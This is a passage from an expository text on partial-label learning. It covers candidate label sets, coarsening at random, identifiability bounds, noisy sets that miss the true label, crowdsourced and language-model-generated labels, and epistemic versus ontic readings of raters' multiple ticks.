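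Candidate sets of the same size can have different ambiguity degrees. Cour and colleagues show that, with q labels and exactly C distractors in every set, the smallest possible ambiguity degree is C/(q − 1), reached when all the wrong labels are equally likely to appear in the set. With five labels and one distractor, that is 0.25. Neighbouring ticks also add one distractor to each set, but they give an ambiguity degree of 1.

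Ratings with a single tick solve the problem. If raters tick just the correct grade 10% of the time, whatever that grade is, g falls to 0.9, and if they do so half the time, it falls to 0.5. A form that requires two ticks removes this information, as does widening every rating by one step in case the rater was unsure.

### Random labels: one set of data, many explanations

Now suppose the label is random given the item. Many patients' cases involve the same medical advice, which is accurate (A) in some cases and inaccurate (B) in others. Raters see each patient's record and tick one or both labels. The classifier sees only the advice, and the candidate sets occur with these frequencies:

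- {A}: 0.4
- {B}: 0.3
- {A, B}: 0.3

Under coverage, A is correct in every case marked {A} and B in every case marked {B}. The ratings do not fix how the remaining 0.3 divides. If A is correct in a share t of the cases marked {A, B}, then

P(A) = 0.4 + 0.3t

Any t from 0 to 1 fits the frequencies exactly, so P(A) can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The frequencies don't even determine which label is likelier, since A is likelier than B if t is above one third and less likely if t is below it. Extra ratings wouldn't resolve this, because they would only measure the same three frequencies more precisely.

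| Explanation | P(A) | How often raters hedge when A is true | How often raters hedge when B is true | Ambiguity degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hedged cases are A | 0.7 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Hedging is equally common for A and B | 0.571 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All hedged cases are B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ambiguity degree is well below 1 in every row, so a small ambiguity degree doesn't guarantee that the candidate sets reveal the true label. Liu and Dietterich's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a classifier with no errors. Any classifier that sees only the advice must give the same prediction for every patient, so it will sometimes be wrong. Always predicting A causes superset errors in 30% of cases and always predicting B causes them in 40%, so their learner would choose A. If all the hedged cases are really B, predicting A is wrong 60% of the time, compared with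 40% for B.

*Learnability with Partial Labels and Adaptive Nearest Neighbors* (Errandonea, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to correct the theory of leveraged weighting. Its two candidate labels appear alone with frequencies 2/9 and 3/9 and together with frequency 4/9. These frequencies fit a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3 for label 1. Both probabilities are compatible with the independent-inclusion model of Wen and colleagues, who intended it to cover random labels. According to the paper, the proofs for leveraged weighting tacitly assume fixed labels, and no algorithm could succeed under the independent-inclusion model for every distribution of random labels.

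A training method still returns a single answer. With frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a classifier that can output any probability for the advice would learn the following values.

| Method | Learned P(A) | Treatment of the cases marked {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.55 | Half count as A and half as B |
| Summed probabilities or progressive reweighting | 0.571 | They divide in the same ratio as A and B overall |
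| Minimum loss | 0.7, or 0.4 from some starting points | They all count as whichever label the classifier already favours |

Progressive reweighting settles at 0.571 whether the true probability is 0.7, 0.4 or anything in between.

Cabannes and colleagues defend the minimum loss on the principle of choosing, among all the label probabilities that fit the sets, those that make the labels most predictable. Here that gives P(A) = 0.7, because the best prediction is then wrong in only 30% of cases. When the data are non-ambiguous, applying this principle gives the single fixed label that fits each item. In this example, it amounts to assuming that raters never hedge about inaccurate advice, which the frequencies don't support.

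### Coarsening at random

The middle row of the table, where hedging is equally common for A and B, follows from coarsening at random. In symbols, the assumption is

P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) for every y in S

The function C may depend on the item and the set, but not on which label in the set is true. Raters may therefore give larger sets to confusing items than to clear ones.

The assumption goes back to Heitjan and Rubin's *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (1991), which treats rounded, grouped, censored and missing data as versions of one problem, in which the researcher observes a set of possible values instead of the exact value. Heitjan and Rubin prove that researchers can ignore the randomness in how the sets arose if the data are coarsened at random and the parameters of the data are distinct from those of the coarsening process. With distinct parameters, learning how often raters hedge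 gives no extra information about how often answers are accurate.

*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) illustrates coarsening at random with two medical tests. Doctors carry out the second test only if the first is positive. After a negative first test, the candidate set contains both possible results of the second. The doctors would have skipped the second test whichever result it would have given, so the set is equally likely under both. Coarsening at random therefore holds, even though the first result determined whether the second test was skipped.

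Jaeger's definition of coarsening at random compares only values with a non-zero probability. If an item has one fixed label, there is only one such value, so the assumption holds automatically and puts no restriction on the raters. Whether the candidate sets reveal the true label then depends on whether some distractor always appears alongside it. The assumption restricts the raters only when the classifier's input leaves more than one label possible.

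Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, call candidate sets "proper" when they satisfy this formula. Their definition leaves out the set of all labels, though the same reasoning applies to it. They prove that the formula is equivalent to a rule for resolving each set:

P(y | x, S) = P(y | x) / (sum of P(k | x) over the labels k in S), for y in S

In the medical example, A and B occur alone in the ratio 4 to 3. The rule divides the hedged cases in the same ratio, which gives P(A) = 4/7, or 0.571. With only two labels, this gives the same estimate as discarding every hedged rating and counting the rest.

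The uniform model and randomly chosen complementary labels are both special cases of proper sets. Wu and colleagues also show that weighting the candidates' losses by the rule above gives the correct average loss on the true labels, whether those labels are fixed or random. PRODEN uses the same weights, but with the classifier's own predictions in place of the unknown P(y | x). The original proof for PRODEN covered only fixed labels, so this result justifies the method more broadly, provided that the sets are proper.

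### Why hedging probably breaks the assumption

A rater usually hedges because of something in the case itself, which may be related to the true label. In the example of advice about tablets, when the dose suits the patient, the doctor sees nothing unusual and ticks "accurate". When the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, the doctor may notice an odd test result without working out what it implies, and tick both labels. This makes the set {A, B} more likely when the advice is inaccurate. The classifier cannot correct for this because the test result is not one of its inputs.

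*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes much the same danger when only some cases have labels. To get a single estimate, it assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing is unrelated to what the label would have been. This may fail when the decision to record a label was based on "soft information", such as interviews or free text, that is missing from the data. When there are only two possible labels, a rater who ticks both has in effect left the label missing, and the patient's record is the soft information.

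A moderate violation of coarsening at random can change the conclusion. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and raters hedge on 20% of accurate cases and 40% of inaccurate ones. Then {A} has frequency 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, {B} has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and {A, B} has the remaining 0.3, as in the example. Given these frequencies, A is the likelier label under coarsening at random, but B is likelier if raters hedge more than twice as often on inaccurate cases as on accurate ones.

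A researcher cannot detect the violation from the ratings in the example, because with two labels, some value of P(A) always makes equal hedging fit the frequencies perfectly. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as test cases whose correct labels the researcher already knows.

### Coarse labels chosen in advance

Coarsening at random is more plausible when something other than the item being labeled determines how precise the label is. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical dog expert and cat expert who label pictures of animals. The dog expert names each breed of dog but calls every cat just "cat", and the cat expert does the reverse. Each expert uses a partition, which divides all the labels into groups that do not overlap. The labeling process picks a partition at random, without regard to the picture,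 and records the group that contains the true label.

Medical raters could work the same way. Suppose half of the cases go to a form that asks only whether the answer is fully accurate, and the other half go to a form that asks only whether it is inaccurate. The possible sets are {accurate} and {partly, inaccurate} on one form, and {accurate, partly} and {inaccurate} on the other. If the true proportions are 50% accurate, 30% partly accurate and 20% inaccurate, and the raters make no mistakes, the frequencies are as follows:

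- {accurate}: 25%
- {partly, inaccurate}: 25%
- {accurate, partly}: 40%
- {inaccurate}: 10%

Doubling the share of {accurate} gives 50%, and doubling the share of {inaccurate} gives 20%, so the remaining 30% must be partly accurate. The researcher recovers all three proportions even though no rater marks an answer as just "partly".

Some mixtures of partitions preserve more information than others. Fotakis and colleagues measure this with a number α between 0 and 1. Their definition uses the total variation distance between two sets of label probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A mixture is α-information preserving if coarsening never shrinks this distance to less than α times its original size. In the medical example, α is 1/2. Fotakis and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate averages over the true labels from the coarse ones,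 with a sample size proportional to 1/α². Halving α therefore quadruples the number of samples guaranteed to be enough. If every partition groups the same two labels together, α is zero and no amount of coarse data can distinguish those labels.

Jaeger shows that these mixtures correspond exactly to a stronger assumption, coarsening completely at random. Statisticians have often considered this assumption unrealistically strong, but Jaeger argues that it is the most reasonable version because only it corresponds to coarsening procedures with a natural robustness property. For human ratings, this is a reason to use forms that fix the level of detail before the rater sees the case, but not to treat a rater's spontaneous hedge as random.

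Raters who always tick two neighbouring grades do not fit this model. When an answer is accurate, they always choose {accurate, partly}, but when it is partly accurate, they sometimes choose {partly, inaccurate} instead. This violates coarsening at random and pushes g to 1.

### Recovery when the hedging rates are known

A researcher who knew how raters produce their candidate sets could avoid assuming coarsening at random. Errandonea and colleagues show exactly when this knowledge is enough to recover the most probable label, whatever the label probabilities are. For each item, every possible true label has a column of numbers, which lists the probability of each candidate set given that label. Recovery is possible if and only if, for each item, the columns are linearly independent, which means that no column is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights.

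For the advice about tablets, suppose the researcher knows that raters hedge on 20% of accurate cases and 40% of inaccurate ones. The columns are:

| Candidate set | When A is true | When B is true |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.8 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.6 |
| {A, B} | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the frequencies determine P(A). Since {A} has frequency 0.4 and occurs in 80% of accurate cases, P(A) is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. P(A) was ambiguous in the original example only because the hedging rates were unknown.

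Knowing the rates does not help if raters always tick two neighbouring grades. A three-grade scale has only two neighbouring pairs, and a five-grade scale has only four, so there are fewer possible sets than labels and the columns cannot be independent. On the three-grade scale, suppose that when the true grade is "partly", raters pair it with each neighbour half the time. Then {accurate, partly} and {partly, inaccurate} each appear half the time, whether the advice is partly accurate in every case or accurate in half of the cases and inaccurate in the other half.

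Errandonea and colleagues call detailed knowledge of the set-generating process highly unrealistic. They give the extreme example of a process that swaps labels according to a fixed code and records only the swapped label. The columns are independent, but nobody can recover the true labels without the code. A developer could estimate hedging rates by mixing in cases with known answers, but would have to assume that raters hedge on those cases as they do on the rest. Single labels collected separately from several raters can also provide information about error rates, under the assumptions of noise models.

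### The most frequent label

When we don't know how the candidate sets were generated, a simple approach is to choose the label that appears in the most sets. This works if the label that appears most often for an item is also the most probable one, which Errandonea and colleagues call the label-aligned condition. This condition is weaker than many earlier ones, and they show that it covers the uniform model, the non-ambiguity condition of Cabannes and colleagues, and fixed labels with an ambiguity degree below 1.

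Since an item often has only one candidate set, their algorithm, PL A-kNN, borrows sets from similar items:

1. Treat every label as possible for the new item.
2. Add the most similar training item not yet used, and calculate how often each remaining label appears in the sets gathered so far.
3. Remove any label that trails the leader by more than a threshold, which shrinks as the number of neighbours grows.
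4. Stop when one label remains. If the algorithm reaches a limit on the number of neighbours, choose the label that came closest to eliminating all the others.

When two labels are nearly tied, the algorithm gathers more neighbours before deciding. In tests on three standard image datasets and two real partial-label datasets, it generally matched or outperformed four other methods, including PRODEN and leveraged weighting. The tests used linear versions of those methods, so they don't show how the algorithm compares with deep networks.

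Errandonea and colleagues prove that PL A-kNN approaches the lowest possible error rate whenever the label-aligned condition holds, and that no algorithm can do so under strictly more general conditions. They prove the second claim by swapping two labels. Suppose B is the most probable label for an item but A appears in more candidate sets. Swapping their probabilities and the ways they generate sets makes A the most probable label but leaves the frequencies of the candidate sets unchanged. The label-aligned condition now holds, but any algorithm that learns to predict B in the original case will still predict B, so it fails.

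In the example with frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A appears in 70% of the sets and B in 60%. Choosing A is right if P(A) is above 0.5, but we can't tell whether it is from the ratings alone.

A wrong choice may still do little damage. Suppose the condition fails on a share G of the items, and the most frequent label on those items is at most θ′ less probable than the best one. Errandonea and colleagues prove that the algorithm's long-run error rate then exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most θ′ × G. If P(A) is really 0.4, choosing A lowers accuracy on that advice by 20 percentage points. If such cases make up 10% of the data and the condition holds elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points.

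### Bounds on the answer

When the ratings do not identify the label probabilities, a researcher can report the range that fits. For any label j, coverage alone implies

P(S = {j}) ≤ P(y = j) ≤ P(j is in S)

The lower bound is the share of sets that contain only j, and the upper bound is the share of all sets that contain j. In the medical example, P(A) lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and P(B) between 0.3 and 0.6. With two labels, the width of each range is the share of hedged ratings. Pooling can make the range wide. Cecil and Freedman's raters split on 23% of the fact-claiming sections. Even if the pooled sets always include the truth, the possible values for the share of sections with an error span 23 percentage points, and the limited sample adds more uncertainty.

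Even assumptions weaker than coarsening at random can narrow the range. A researcher might assume from experience that raters hedge at most twice as often on one label as on the other. P(A) in the example then lies between 0.50 and 0.63, so B cannot be the more likely label. If the limit were three times, B could be more likely.

The ranges can also guide predictions. If advice has the frequencies 0.55 for {A}, 0.20 for {B} and 0.25 for {A, B}, A is the likelier label however the {A, B} cases divide, because its lower bound is above one half. With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ranges for A and B overlap, and a cautious system could withhold its prediction and ask for a more precise rating. *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option* presents a nearest-neighbour method that can reject uncertain predictions. Abstention helps with unidentified labels only if the system bases its uncertainty estimate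 on the whole range. A classifier that reports only 0.571 for A would favour A slightly, and more data would make that estimate more precise without resolving the ambiguity.

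## Does the candidate set contain the truth?

The range of 0.4 to 0.7 for P(A) in the medical example holds only if every candidate set contains the true label. If one set in ten may omit it, the range widens to 0.3 to 0.8, because the omissions could all be in cases marked {A} or all in cases marked {B}. A researcher needs items with known answers to measure how often people omit the true label.

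### Ten workers per photograph

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) hired workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, each of which shows one of ten things, such as a truck or a dog. Ten workers labelled each photograph, and each worker could tick several labels. The resulting dataset, PLCIFAR10, has 502,190 candidate sets with 712,109 labels in total, or about 1.4 per set. Workers earned one cent for every ten photographs, so some labels are probably careless.

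Judging from the paper's chart, a single worker's set omits the true label for roughly a quarter of the photographs, and pooling more workers' sets lowers the rate. Wang and colleagues give exact rates for two versions of the dataset.

| Version | Candidate set for each photograph | Average size | Sets that miss the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Every label that any of the ten workers ticked | 4.87 | 0.13% |
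| Vaguest | The largest set that any one worker gave | 3.49 | 17.56% |

A large candidate set can still omit the true label. Even the workers who chose the most labels for a photograph left out the right one more than one time in six.

The pooled labels of all ten workers almost always include the true one, but they miss it more often than they would if the workers' mistakes were independent. Ten independent workers who each omit the true label a quarter of the time would all omit it on about one photograph in a million. In PLCIFAR10, all ten omitted it on about 65 of the 50,000 photographs. Almost everyone probably misidentifies some photographs, and CIFAR-10's own label may be wrong for a few.

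Some distractors are much more common than others. In the Aggregate version, the set for a truck includes "automobile" 94% of the time, while the set for a dog includes "truck" only 12% of the time. Neither the uniform model nor independent inclusion with one fixed probability allows for such differences. The 94% rate also means that the ambiguity degree is at least 0.94.

Photographs with a known answer are a favourable case. Almost any adult can recognise a truck, but a rater may lack the medical knowledge to spot an error in a chatbot's answer. The border between "accurate" and "partly" is also less clear than the border between a truck and a dog. Raters of AI outputs probably miss the truth more often than these workers did, and there is usually no answer key for calculating how often. Some outputs may not have a single correct rating.

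### What pooling gains and costs

Suppose each of five raters independently ticks the true label with probability 0.8 and a given distractor with probability 0.15. The union of their selections misses the truth only if all five raters miss it, so it contains the truth with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997. But it also contains the distractor with probability 1 − 0.85⁵ = 0.56.

The union and the intersection are the two extremes, and a cut-off between them can work better than either.

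| Ticks needed, out of five | Set contains the truth | Set contains a given distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 99.97% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 16.5% |
| 3 (majority) | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 (intersection) | 32.8% | 0.01% |

With ten possible labels, the union would contain five distractors on average. Requiring two ticks would cut this to about 1.5 and lower coverage by less than one percentage point. With only three raters, the same rule lowers coverage more, from 99.2% to 89.6%.

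These figures depend on the raters being independent. If 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake that no rater can recognise, coverage may stay near 95% however many raters the researcher adds. A researcher who has recorded how many raters ticked each label can also avoid choosing a cut-off, for example by using those counts as weights, as Jin and Ghahramani did with votes.

### Sets that contradict one another

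Suppose several raters each give a set of possible labels for the same item, and the item has a single true label. If no label appears in all of their sets, at least one set leaves out the true label, and we can tell this without an answer key.

Item 2 of the running example, with the sets {accurate}, {inaccurate} and {partly, inaccurate}, fails this test. The test doesn't show which raters were wrong. If the answer is inaccurate, only rater 1 missed the truth, but if it is partly accurate, raters 1 and 2 both did.

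The test also gives a minimum number of misses. If n raters judge an item and the most popular label appears in m of their sets, at least n − m of the sets miss the truth. For item 2, the minimum is 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose 1,000 items have three raters each, and on 300 of them the most popular label appears in only two sets. At least 300 of the 3,000 sets then miss the truth, so the miss rate is at least 10%.

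The test also works with forced choices, but it is cruder because every disagreement counts as a miss. Sets make it possible to distinguish contradiction from hedging. For example, {accurate, partly} and {partly, inaccurate} are compatible, because both raters are right if the answer is partly accurate.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the candidate set contains the truth. The raters of item 1 all ticked "partly", but they may all have overlooked the same serious mistake. The researcher also has to run the test before pooling the ratings, because their union doesn't show whether the raters contradicted one another.

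### Twenty-seven algorithms on the same data

Most partial-label algorithms were not designed for candidate sets that omit the true label, and the older test collections rarely include such sets. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PLENCH, compares 27 algorithms on 11 datasets. Nine are older collections that draw their candidate sets from sources such as photo captions and web tags. Seven of the nine have a miss rate of zero, and the highest rate is 0.97%. The other two datasets are versions of PLCIFAR10.

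The table shows the accuracy of some of the algorithms on PLCIFAR10 with ResNet, a standard type of image network.

| Algorithm | Aggregate | Vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| PRODEN (progressive reweighting) | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Summed probabilities | 80.7% | 71.8% |
| Leveraged weighting | 55.3% | 60.2% |
| Averaging with a bounded loss (ABS-GCE) | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| DIRK (distillation and contrastive training) | 85.9% | 80.3% |
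| FREDIS (designed for missing truths) | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| ALIM (designed for missing truths) | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| PiCO+ (designed for missing truths) | 60.1% | 61.6% |

PRODEN, a relatively simple algorithm from 2020, matches or beats most of the later ones. No algorithm is best in every test. DIRK leads by five points on the Vaguest version, but it falls behind PRODEN on both versions when the network is changed to DenseNet. The results also show that artificial sets can be misleading. Leveraged weighting beat PRODEN when its inventors added distractors to CIFAR-10 at random, but it trails by 31 points on the Aggregate sets that people made.

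PRODEN is 11 points more accurate on the Aggregate version than on the Vaguest one, even though the Aggregate sets are larger. For this algorithm, extra distractors seem to reduce accuracy less than missing true labels do, at least when ten raters are available.

Earlier comparisons were often unfair to the simple algorithms. Many papers choose an algorithm's settings by checking accuracy on a separate set of items with true labels, but partial-label learning assumes that no such labels exist. If they did, it would often be better to train on them, as Wang and colleagues found for many algorithms that need little tuning. They also point to two papers that tested the same algorithms on the same two datasets with identical networks and code but ranked them quite differently, and they suspect small differences in data preparation and settings were the cause. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in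 *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, conclude that such flaws led researchers to systematically underestimate the earlier, simpler algorithms.

PLENCH includes a way of choosing settings without true labels. The covering rate is the share of held-out items on which the classifier's prediction falls inside the candidate set. If coverage holds and every distractor appears with the same probability c, a classifier with accuracy A has an expected covering rate of

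A + c × (1 − A)

With A = 0.9 and c = 0.4, for example, the rate is 0.94. The classifier with the highest expected covering rate is then also the most accurate. PLCIFAR10 violates both conditions, but the covering rate still works well there. Using true labels to choose PRODEN's settings and decide when to stop training would have raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points on the Aggregate version and 2 points on the Vaguest one.

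Reported results on these data continue to improve with newer algorithms. *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2026) presents CAD, which outperforms DIRK and another strong algorithm, ABLE, on PLCIFAR10.

### Training when the truth may be missing

Noisy partial-label learning allows some candidate sets to omit the true label. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this version of the problem and studied the method of averaging the loss over the candidate labels. It proves that this method is robust when the loss has an upper limit, under mild assumptions about how strongly the true label dominates the others. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit and may not be robust.

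The reason is easiest to see with sets of one label. Suppose 100 very similar answers are all accurate, but raters marked 80 of them {accurate} and the other 20 {partly}. If the classifier gives "accurate" a probability of 0.999, the logarithmic loss on each faulty set is 6.9, and it keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain. The best fit is therefore 0.8 for "accurate" and 0.2 for "partly". With the bounded loss 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label, the loss on a faulty set is at most 1, and the best fit gives "accurate" a probability of 1.

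In Lv and colleagues' experiments, averaging with a bounded loss matched PRODEN when the sets contained the truth and beat it when some did not. This robustness evidently doesn't ensure high accuracy. On PLCIFAR10, ABS-GCE, which uses this approach, is level with PRODEN on the Vaguest version but 12 points behind on the Aggregate one. A second bounded loss reaches only about 55% on both.

Peng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Separation Guided Candidate Label Reconstruction for Noisy Partial Label Learning*, prove a bound that includes both the miss rate and the size of the sets. Let ε be the share of sets that miss the truth, α the average size of the sets that contain it, and M the largest possible loss. A classifier trained by averaging then has an average loss on the true labels that exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

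2M × (1 − (1 − ε)/α) + terms that shrink as the training data grow

Fewer misses and smaller sets both lower the bound. But since no loss exceeds M, the bound is informative only when (1 − ε)/α is above one half. For example, the ratio is 0.6 when 10% of sets miss the truth and the others average 1.5 labels. On PLCIFAR10, if the average size of all the sets stands in for α, the ratio is only about 0.21 for the Aggregate version and 0.24 for the Vaguest one, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either.

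The method that Peng and colleagues propose tries to find the faulty sets and repair them:

1. Train a network briefly on the original sets.
2. For each item, compare the network's prediction within the candidate set with its average prediction for similar items.
3. If the two disagree strongly, treat the set as faulty and build a new one from the labels outside it, since a missing truth must be among them.
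4. If they agree, keep the set but remove its unlikely members.
5. In uncertain cases, swap the least likely candidate for the most likely label outside the set.
6. Continue training on the new sets, and repeat.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this improved accuracy by 11.57% over the best earlier method when many candidate sets lacked the true label. The researchers had removed these labels themselves, at random.

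Human labels are a harder test. In *Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning*, Saravanan, Manwani and Gandhi (2024) tested their method, PALS, on photographs of plants, the sea floor and plankton that several people had labelled. PALS gives each item the most common label in the sets of its 15 nearest neighbours, trains on the most reliable results, and adds the network's confident predictions to the sets. The pooled sets rarely missed the true label with ten annotators per image, but often missed it with three. Going from ten annotators to three lowered PALS's accuracy by only about one point on the plants and the sea floor, and not at all on the plankton.

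However, candidate sets were not always the best way to use these labels. With three annotators, DivideMix, which trains on single noisy labels, reached 92.0% accuracy on the plankton dataset, compared with 90.2% for PALS. ALIM reached 23.8% there, although it was designed for candidate sets that may omit the true label and was the most accurate of the three methods on the plant dataset.

A missing true label is harder to restore when the wrong labels in the set resemble it. In *Neighbor-aware Label Refinement*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a goose labeled {swan, stork, duck}. Their method adds a label to the set if the network gives it a high enough average probability on similar images. They prove that the missing true label will pass a suitable threshold, but the proof assumes that the network's probabilities are close to the true ones, with an error that depends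 on how faulty the sets are.

All of these repairs rely on similar items having better labels. If raters overlook the same dangerous drug interaction in every answer that mentions it, the neighbouring answers will have the same faulty labels, and the mistake will look correct. Experiments usually create faulty sets by removing true labels at random, which doesn't test for this.

### Candidate sets from language models

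Language models can also supply candidate sets, with the same trade-off between coverage and size. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 label texts and then trained a smaller language model on those labels. One of their six tasks was to sort questions into six types, such as questions whose answer is a place or a number.

| How GPT-3.5 labelled each question | Average labels | Sets that contain the truth | Accuracy of the smaller model |
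|---|---|---|---|
| Give one label | 1 | 71.1% | 81.0% |
| Give one label, and add others if unsure | 1.07 | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| Give one label 40 times, then pool the answers | 1.39 | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Give all possible labels | 1.70 | 89.1% | 87.8% |

GPT-3.5 rarely added labels when told to add them only if unsure, so coverage rose by less than four points. Asking for all possible labels was much more effective. The pooled answers contained the truth more often than the "if unsure" sets but produced a slightly less accurate model, so coverage alone doesn't determine how useful the sets are.

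The smaller model learns by progressive reweighting, as in PRODEN. If its prediction for an item lies outside the candidate set, training also sets that item aside, because the set may not contain the true label. The item returns with the predicted label if the model becomes confident enough. When Xia and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 to choose from its own list of all possible labels, it was right on 71.0% of the training questions, no better than when it gave a single label. The smaller model reached 79.7% on the same questions, presumably because it could compare the candidate sets of many similar questions.

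Training on labels from people still gave 97.8% on the test questions, ten points more than training on the best candidate sets. Current models are much better than GPT-3.5, so their candidate sets would probably leave out the correct label less often.

People can also correct the sets that models produce. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models label images and people correct only those on which the models disagree. This saves labour, but like the empty-intersection test, it misses shared errors, because nobody checks an image to which all the models give the same wrong label.

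## One hidden truth or several correct answers

Correcting a candidate set makes sense only if the item has one correct label. This is a safe assumption for the photographs in PLCIFAR10, because a picture of a truck isn't also a picture of a dog. It is less safe when people judge whether a joke is toxic or which of two replies is more helpful, because a rater who ticks two options may be giving two correct answers.

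### Two readings of the same set

*Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of set that can look identical in a dataset. An epistemic set describes incomplete knowledge of a single value. For example, someone who knows a president's date of birth only roughly may give a range of dates, exactly one of which is right. An ontic set is a complete description whose members all apply together, such as the languages a person speaks.

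A rater who ticks both "accurate" and "partly" may mean that one of them is right but they don't know which (the epistemic reading), or that both are right (the ontic reading). Partial-label learning always uses the epistemic reading.

The choice affects even simple statistics. In the earlier example of medical advice, the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} had frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the sets are epistemic, A is correct in between 40% and 70% of cases. If they are ontic, A is correct in exactly 70% of cases and B in 60%. These add up to more than 100% because both labels are correct in 30% of cases.

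Couso and Dubois also note that an epistemic set is likely to change as the observer learns more. A birth certificate would narrow the range of dates to one day, whereas a bilingual person would still have two languages however much the observer learned. A researcher could therefore test the single-truth assumption by giving raters more time and reference material, then checking whether they still tick two labels. If they drop one, they were probably unsure. If they keep both, both labels may be correct, or the raters may need information that nobody has.

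Some analyses give the same result whether a set of values hides one true value or contains several correct ones. *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic* (Schollmeyer, 2019) shows this for stochastic dominance between groups of interval-valued data. Roughly, one group dominates another if, at every cut-off, at least as large a share of its values lies above the cut-off.

What a classifier should learn, however, depends on which reading applies. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, argues that a model should predict sets if the data are ontic, and should help find the precise value behind each set if they are epistemic. For epistemic data, Hüllermeier uses the minimum loss over the members of the set and treats the member that achieves it as the most plausible truth. This procedure relies on the model's assumptions without testing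 them, so it returns a "most plausible" label even when every member of the set is correct.

Another approach is to keep the uncertainty in the prediction by using a credal predictor, which returns a set of probability distributions instead of one. But according to *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), existing credal predictors in deep learning assume that the training labels are precise, so they don't address what it means when a rater ticks two labels.

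### Why a rater might tick two labels

Raters may tick a second option because they are uncertain, but *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) describes two other reasons. A task is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker means, and it is vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Guerdan and colleagues use the term rating indeterminacy for the resulting condition, in which a rater may consider several ratings correct. A rater can also tick two options because they are tied.

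| Reason | Example | What would remove the second tick | Reading of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The rater has forgotten a drug's maximum dose | Looking up the dose | Epistemic |
| Ambiguity | A user asks if a dose is safe without giving the patient's age | Learning the patient's age | Epistemic for one patient, ontic for the question as written |
| Vagueness | The instructions do not define "toxic" | Deciding what counts as toxic | Ontic until someone decides |
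| Tie | Two replies are equally good | Nothing, unless the form changes | Ontic if the question is which replies are acceptable |

The advice about tablets was ambiguous in this sense because its accuracy depended on the patient. Couso and Dubois allow for such cases, where the unknown quantity varies, as daily rainfall does. The set then limits which probability distributions are possible, rather than containing one fixed true value.

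Vagueness is different because no fact about the item is missing. One developer may decide that "toxic" includes mild insults and another that it doesn't, without either being mistaken about any comment. Training a partial-label method on comments labeled both "toxic" and "not toxic" would in effect make the definition depend on which labels happen to occur alone on similar comments, rather than on the developer's decision.

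A rater can tick the same two options for any of the four reasons. Response sets don't fully resolve this ambiguity, because an unsure rater may also consider both options reasonable. A follow-up question, such as "Could both of these be right, or only one?", would help distinguish the cases.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a chatbot states that a village had 212 inhabitants in 1650, and a rater ticks both "true" and "unverifiable". In everyday language, both labels could apply, since a claim may be true even if no record confirms it. But if the instructions define "true" as "a reliable source confirms this" and "unverifiable" as "no reliable source settles this", the labels exclude each other. The rater then probably means that there may be a source they haven't found, so the set is epistemic under these definitions.

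A rater who marks a joke both "toxic" and "not toxic" probably has two interpretations in mind. The joke might be teasing between friends but an insult between strangers, or it might break a strict standard but pass a lenient one. The set is ontic because each label is correct under one interpretation. Guerdan and colleagues would leave the final decision to whoever uses the ratings. A children's website, for example, could block every joke that is toxic under any reasonable interpretation.

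Ratings of two equally good replies are harder to classify. If the form has no tie option, a rater may tick both "A is better" and "B is better". Both statements are literally false, and the form lacks the correct label, "equally good", so the set violates coverage. If the form instead asks which replies are acceptable, both ticks are correct and the set is ontic.

Undecided survey respondents present a similar problem. *Statistical modelling in surveys without neglecting the undecided*, a 2015 symposium paper published by SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, treats their answers as ontic data. A person torn between two options has no hidden choice to uncover, and the pair accurately describes their current position.

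In the last case, a doctor considers four diagnoses but ranks only two, placing pneumonia above bronchitis and leaving out asthma and heart failure. *Superset Learning Based on Generalized Loss Minimization* (Hüllermeier and Cheng, 2015) represents an incomplete ranking by all the complete rankings that preserve its order. Pneumonia comes above bronchitis in 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four diagnoses. In those 12, pneumonia can be anywhere from first to third and bronchitis from second to fourth.

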